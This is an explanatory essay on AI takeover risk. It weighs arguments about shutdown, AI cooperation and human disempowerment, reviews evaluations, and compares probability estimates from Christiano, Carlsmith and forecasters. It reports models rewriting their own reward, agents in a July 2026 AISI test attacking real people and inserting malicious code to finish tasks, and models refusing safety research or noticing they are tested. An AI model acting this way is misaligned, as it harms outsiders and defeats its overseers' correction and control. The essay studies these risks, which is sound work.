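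People could try to switch the AI systems off, but 80,000 Hours compares this to shutting down Google's services, which run on millions of servers in dozens of places. By then, switching off the AI systems might also wreck the economy.

It is less clear that the systems would cooperate. AI systems from different companies might have different goals and keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AI systems will not protect people if the systems are willing to work together against them. That is a large assumption, because rival models lack the obvious basis for cooperation that copies of one model have, and even copies might work against one another if each pursued its own reward.

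### Power to do things and power over people

Bales argues that humans will not necessarily lose power if AI systems gain a great deal of it, and that assuming they will confuses two meanings of the word. Power-to is the ability to do things, and power-over is the ability to make others do things they otherwise would not. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains power-to, and so may the patients. Instrumental convergence is about power-to, so it does not by itself show that anyone else loses power.

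Bales describes three ways humans might lose power, and each needs further assumptions. The first is domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people. They might use it to make people work for them, or to stop people from switching them off or building rivals. Domination requires what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone of abilities, where AI systems are strong enough to control people, but not so strong that human labour is useless to them and human resistance harmless. Force must also work better than trade. Countries often buy what they want from each other because war is expensive and they might lose, and AI systems might prefer trade for the same reasons, especially if humans had AI systems on their side.

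Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives because they cannot get things like food and shelter. AI systems could cause it by taking the resources people need, without controlling anyone, so it does not require a Goldilocks zone. But it does require either at least some systems with goals so broadly scoped that they always have a use for more resources, or a great many systems that each take a little.

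Disenfranchisement means humanity no longer has a say in how civilisation develops. It is also most likely if AI systems have broadly scoped goals, but people could remain alive and comfortable. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. This requires the systems to care a little about humans, or to fear human weapons enough to leave people alone.

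80,000 Hours argues that takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives, because the future would depend on the goals of AI systems that might not value art, love or preventing suffering. The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks that humans should welcome AI systems as their successors. 80,000 Hours replies that people should get to choose whether that happens, rather than lose control of the future because developers failed to control what they built.

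Bales considers the case for human disempowerment relatively strong if AI systems are far more capable than people, have broadly scoped goals and pursue power without limit. He finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and is sceptical of takeover himself. But he points out that radical disempowerment does not require every assumption to be true. Someone who refutes the argument for domination, for example, still has to answer the argument for incapacitation.

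### Tests on real models

Cotra expected the evidence to stay ambiguous for a long time, because a model that passes every test may have learned only what the tests measure. Research from 2026 has not solved this problem.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of the property, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. They judged six properties "weakly plausible": agency, persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward), pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, self-preservation and strategic deception. The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Two studies of whether models can copy themselves without help had conflicting results, so the reviewers called that property "speculative".

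In one study that bears directly on Cotra's argument, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models in a series of settings that were increasingly easy to cheat in. Some models then rewrote their own reward without being trained to. They did this in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training did not eliminate it. However, Uuk and colleagues judged situational awareness "weakly implausible", and Alex needs it to play the training game. More generous scoring reverses this verdict, and the review covers only models released up to mid-2025.

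*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed cases, although some of the models often refused to do the work. This counts against the idea that capable models generally undermine their developers, but the result applies only to those four models under the test conditions.

A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, went worse. AISI was testing models' hacking abilities with internet access on and some safety filters off. Its *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by AI agents against real people and organisations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 instances, involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and says AISI knew of no real-world harm. In the most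 serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly developed software project. AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and Cyber Daily reports that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

The incident is evidence that models will harm outsiders to complete a task, as in Karnofsky's television example. It is much weaker evidence of long-term goals, because the agents appear to have been trying to finish the work AISI gave them.

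In October AISI published an investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour. When its researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Being able to identify what people consider wrong is therefore not enough to make a model safe. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

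## Reading and making a probability estimate

There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a probability, so researchers who give a percentage are stating how strongly they believe one will happen. Christiano's figures are a good place to start because he broke them into parts. He published them in April 2023, largely because people had misread some numbers he gave on a podcast.

### Christiano's 22%

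Christiano gave three main figures:

- The probability of AI takeover is 22%. This consists of 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a takeover by later systems that AI builds.
- The probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI is 20%, where "powerful" means able to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11%, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, for 9%.
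- The probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI is 46%. This is the 22% for takeover, plus the 9% for mass death without a takeover, plus 15% for other failures during a period of rapid change, such as a permanent dystopia.

These figures overlap, which is easier to see after splitting them into separate outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
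| AI takeover, and most people die | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9% |
| No takeover and most people survive, but the future is ruined in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The two takeover rows add up to 22%, slightly less than half of the 46% probability of a ruined future. Takeover also differs from mass death, since most people survive in about half of the takeovers and nearly half of the probability of mass death comes from other causes.

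The even split between the takeover rows is approximate, because the 11% counts only deaths within ten years of powerful AI. Christiano said almost all of his takeover probability falls within those ten years, but his views weren't precise enough to separate that portion from the total. The 54% is not his probability of a good future, because it includes futures that are terrible but not irreversible. One reader gave the example of an immortal dictator who rules for a thousand years before things improve.

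Christiano told readers to treat the numbers as having 0.5 significant figures. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. The 22% looks precise only because it is a sum, and the difference between it and someone else's 30% may not be meaningful. Only the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build was closely related to his job, and he advised people not to defer even to that estimate.

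All of these figures take into account whatever people will do to prevent a takeover. Christiano estimated that without any such effort, the probability of takeover by AI that humans build would be roughly 50% instead of 15%, and that an eventual takeover would be 80–90% likely if nobody ever made any effort. But he warned that "no effort" is hard to define. A company that fixes a deceptive product to keep its customers is making some effort, even if it never thinks about takeover. Cotra's conclusion that takeover is more likely than not assumes weak precautions, so it is more comparable to Christiano's 50% than to his 22%.

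### The podcast and the headlines

On the Bankless podcast, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead at perhaps 10–20%. He also said the chance of doom shortly after human-level AI might be up to 50/50. Noor Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used the top of the first range in its headline. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* used the 50% figure, while Fortune (2023) wrote of a "non-zero chance".

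The "apocalypse" headline had a basis, since Christiano mentioned mass death when he gave his estimate, but it left out the lower end of his range. His written estimate for a takeover in which most people die is 11%. The 50% figure is close to his 46% estimate for a ruined future, but most people survive in more than half of that 46%.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first made public in 2021, divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true, and multiplies these probabilities to get his overall estimate.

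| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
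| **They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity** | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Disempowerment occurs at the premise in bold, so Carlsmith's implied probability of takeover is 5.4%. This is close to his final answer of about 5% because he is nearly sure that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. The difference would matter a lot for someone less sure.

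In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. For the original estimate, low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also noted that the product is a lower bound, because AI could cause such a catastrophe even if a premise were false. For example, somebody without a strong incentive to build a dangerous system might still build one out of scientific curiosity.

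Critics think multiplying so many probabilities pushes the estimate down. People hesitate to give any one step a probability near 100%, and even six steps at 90% each come to only 53%. They may also forget that if the early steps have gone badly, the later ones become more likely to go badly too. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

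In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland objects that the steps are about whether people will avoid a catastrophe, when they could be about whether people will reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state also takes several successes, multiplying their probabilities would make safety look improbable instead. Guessing the overall probability directly doesn't solve the problem, because the person guessing can overlook how many separate things have to happen.

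The calculation is more useful for finding out where people disagree. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asked a dozen reviewers for their own probabilities. Their totals ran from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thorstad thought powerful AI was likely, at 75%, but gave only 0.1% to the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build and 0.5% to disempowerment.

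Two reviewers can also agree on the total for opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both estimated about 2%. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that people could build such systems by 2070, but a 95% chance of very costly failures if the earlier premises held. The engineer put the same two probabilities at 90% and 10%. If both became certain that people could build such systems by 2070, and changed nothing else, Wallace's total would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to only about 2.5%.

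### Forecasters and researchers, 2022–2023

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions, mostly about events in the near future. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 of them to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises. Working alone in September 2022, they gave the whole argument a median probability of 0.3%. In May 2023, after they had discussed the questions and others had joined, the median was 1%.

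In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith compared these answers with his own. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises, so they took seriously both powerful AI and the difficulty of making it safe. They differed from him most on whether costly failures would grow until they disempowered humanity (5%, against his 40%) and whether that would be an existential catastrophe (40%, against his 95%).

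Multiplying the group's medians gives a probability of about 0.5% for disempowerment and 0.2% for catastrophe, but when the group estimated catastrophe as a whole, they said 1%. Catastrophe requires disempowerment, so it cannot have a 1% probability if disempowerment has only 0.5%. Because the estimates conflict, no single number represents what the group thought about takeover.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly in response, because the superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how well a good record on short-term questions predicts accuracy on questions about 2070. He also pointed out that whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question. That seems right, and it is a reason to ask forecasters about takeover separately from whether it would be a catastrophe. But Christiano's definition of takeover includes a condition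 about values, so forecasters who use it would still have to answer part of the ethical question.

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, gave a much higher estimate. According to the newsletter Future Matters, in 2022 the group put the probability of an existential catastrophe through misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. That deadline is 30 years later than Carlsmith's, which may explain part of the gap. Recruitment may also contribute, since Samotsvety had added some members through social connections and leaned towards effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Most members had read Carlsmith's report, so ignorance of the argument probably does not explain why the superforecasters were less worried.

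Other surveys were about deaths. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament that brought together superforecasters and experts on various risks. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe by the same date, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. A takeover that killed few people would not count as either.

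A larger survey in 2023 covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was 5%, the same as in 2022. This is a poor estimate of the probability of takeover, since a takeover could happen without such an outcome, and such an outcome without a takeover. Some respondents may also have chosen 5% because it is a small round number.

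These estimates are now mostly of historical interest. In May 2023 the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans at most work, would exist by 2070. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on such risks, gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. The attendees are not a neutral sample, but progress since 2023 has made the superforecasters' dates look very late.

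### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most recent estimates specifically of takeover come from individuals. The philosopher William MacAskill gave a range of 1% to 40% for existential risk from AI takeover in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue for the claim in the title. His practical conclusion is the same across this wide range. He thinks people should try many technical and political measures that each help a little, because the risk is serious but not close to certain.

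When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent in September 2026, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He had become much more worried about the near future since 2023, partly because AI might soon automate AI research. His 2023 estimate for takeover by AI that humans build was also 15%, but it had no calendar deadline.

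In 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the probability of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that a takeover would kill many people but is unlikely to cause human extinction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, and lead to extinction about 25% of the time. Another commenter put the expected share of people killed at around 89%, because they thought a takeover would probably kill either relatively few people or everyone. Greenblatt thinks disagreements of this size should not usually change what anybody does about the risk.

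Multiplying Shlegeris's 35% by Greenblatt's 25% gives about a 9% chance of extinction through takeover. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave the chance of human extinction within a decade as over 10%. Shlegeris might seem more than three times as worried, but on extinction the two numbers are close. (They don't match exactly, because Greenblatt counts extinctions up to 300 years after the takeover.)

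Zachary Freitas-Groff's *AI Reference Classes* (2023) also gives different probabilities for AI gaining control and for human extinction. He compared advanced AI with earlier cases such as the rise of human intelligence and the growth of corporations. Depending on the comparison, he estimated a 5% to 60% chance of AI controlling the resources that humans control today, and a 0.01% to about 17% chance of human extinction by 2070.

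Hubinger's number became public while he was defending a resignation post by his colleague Jacob Coxon, which drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists it alongside the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for extinction and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". People often call all such numbers "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all, and these figures cannot be compared directly.

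The summit attendees' median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, and one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One would not apply the term to a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's humans were gone.

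The table sets out what some of the main estimates cover.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | No calendar date | None | 22% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from AI disempowering humanity | 2070 | None | 5%, later above 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | The same | 2070 | None | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | Extinction or drastic loss of potential after losing control of AGI | 2200 | AGI by 2070 | 6% |
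| Samotsvety, 2022 | Existential catastrophe through misaligned AI takeover | 2100 | None | 25% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 3% |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover | Ten years | None | 35% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | Ten years | None | Over 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years | None | 15% |

### Common errors

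The headlines about Christiano replaced one event with another, and it is just as easy to drop a condition. Future Matters also gives a Samotsvety estimate of 38% for any existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. Quoting that as the group's probability of takeover would drop the condition about AGI and replace "any existential catastrophe" with takeover.

Adding overlapping risks is another mistake. Christiano's estimates of 22% for takeover, 20% for mass death and 15% for other failures add up to 57%, but that sum double-counts takeovers that kill most people. The correct total is 46%.

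Dividing one estimate by another can reveal a problem that neither shows alone. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his probability of doom at about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Extinction by 2050 therefore makes up at least three quarters of his probability of doom. A critic thought that share far too high, even though his own probability of doom was 60%.

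The hardest problem is the lack of an agreed test for whether a takeover has happened. Carlsmith said that his premises were too imprecise for a prediction market, where people bet on questions with definite answers. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and another gave the overall probability as "20% or around 0%". Christiano doesn't give a detailed test for his phrase "govern the world". Greenblatt's definition of extinction shows how much detail a test can need. It requires every human to be dead within 300 years because of the takeover, and it doesn't count people as dead if they consented to having their minds uploaded to computers.

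Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by also predicting earlier events that are easier to check. The superforecasters' medians imply about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI will cause over $1 trillion of damage by 2070. Accountants could estimate the damage, though people might still argue about whether the systems had been seeking power.

### A checklist for stating an estimate

1. Name the event. Say whether it includes power that people hand over, takeovers that people later reverse, and coups by humans who use AI.
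2. Give a calendar deadline. "Within ten years of powerful AI" leaves the reader to guess when powerful AI will arrive.
3. State any conditions, such as AGI arriving by a certain date or nobody trying to prevent a takeover.
4. Give separate probabilities for most people dying and for everyone dying.
5. Say who made the estimate, when, and whether they guessed the total or multiplied steps.
6. Round the number and give a range.
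7. Describe what an observer would have to see to conclude that the event had happened.

Christiano's 2026 estimate does fairly well on this list. Taking everything into account, he gives a 15% chance of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control by September 2029, and he says the number is a subjective belief rather than the output of a precise model. But he doesn't say how anyone could tell by then that the loss was irreversible.
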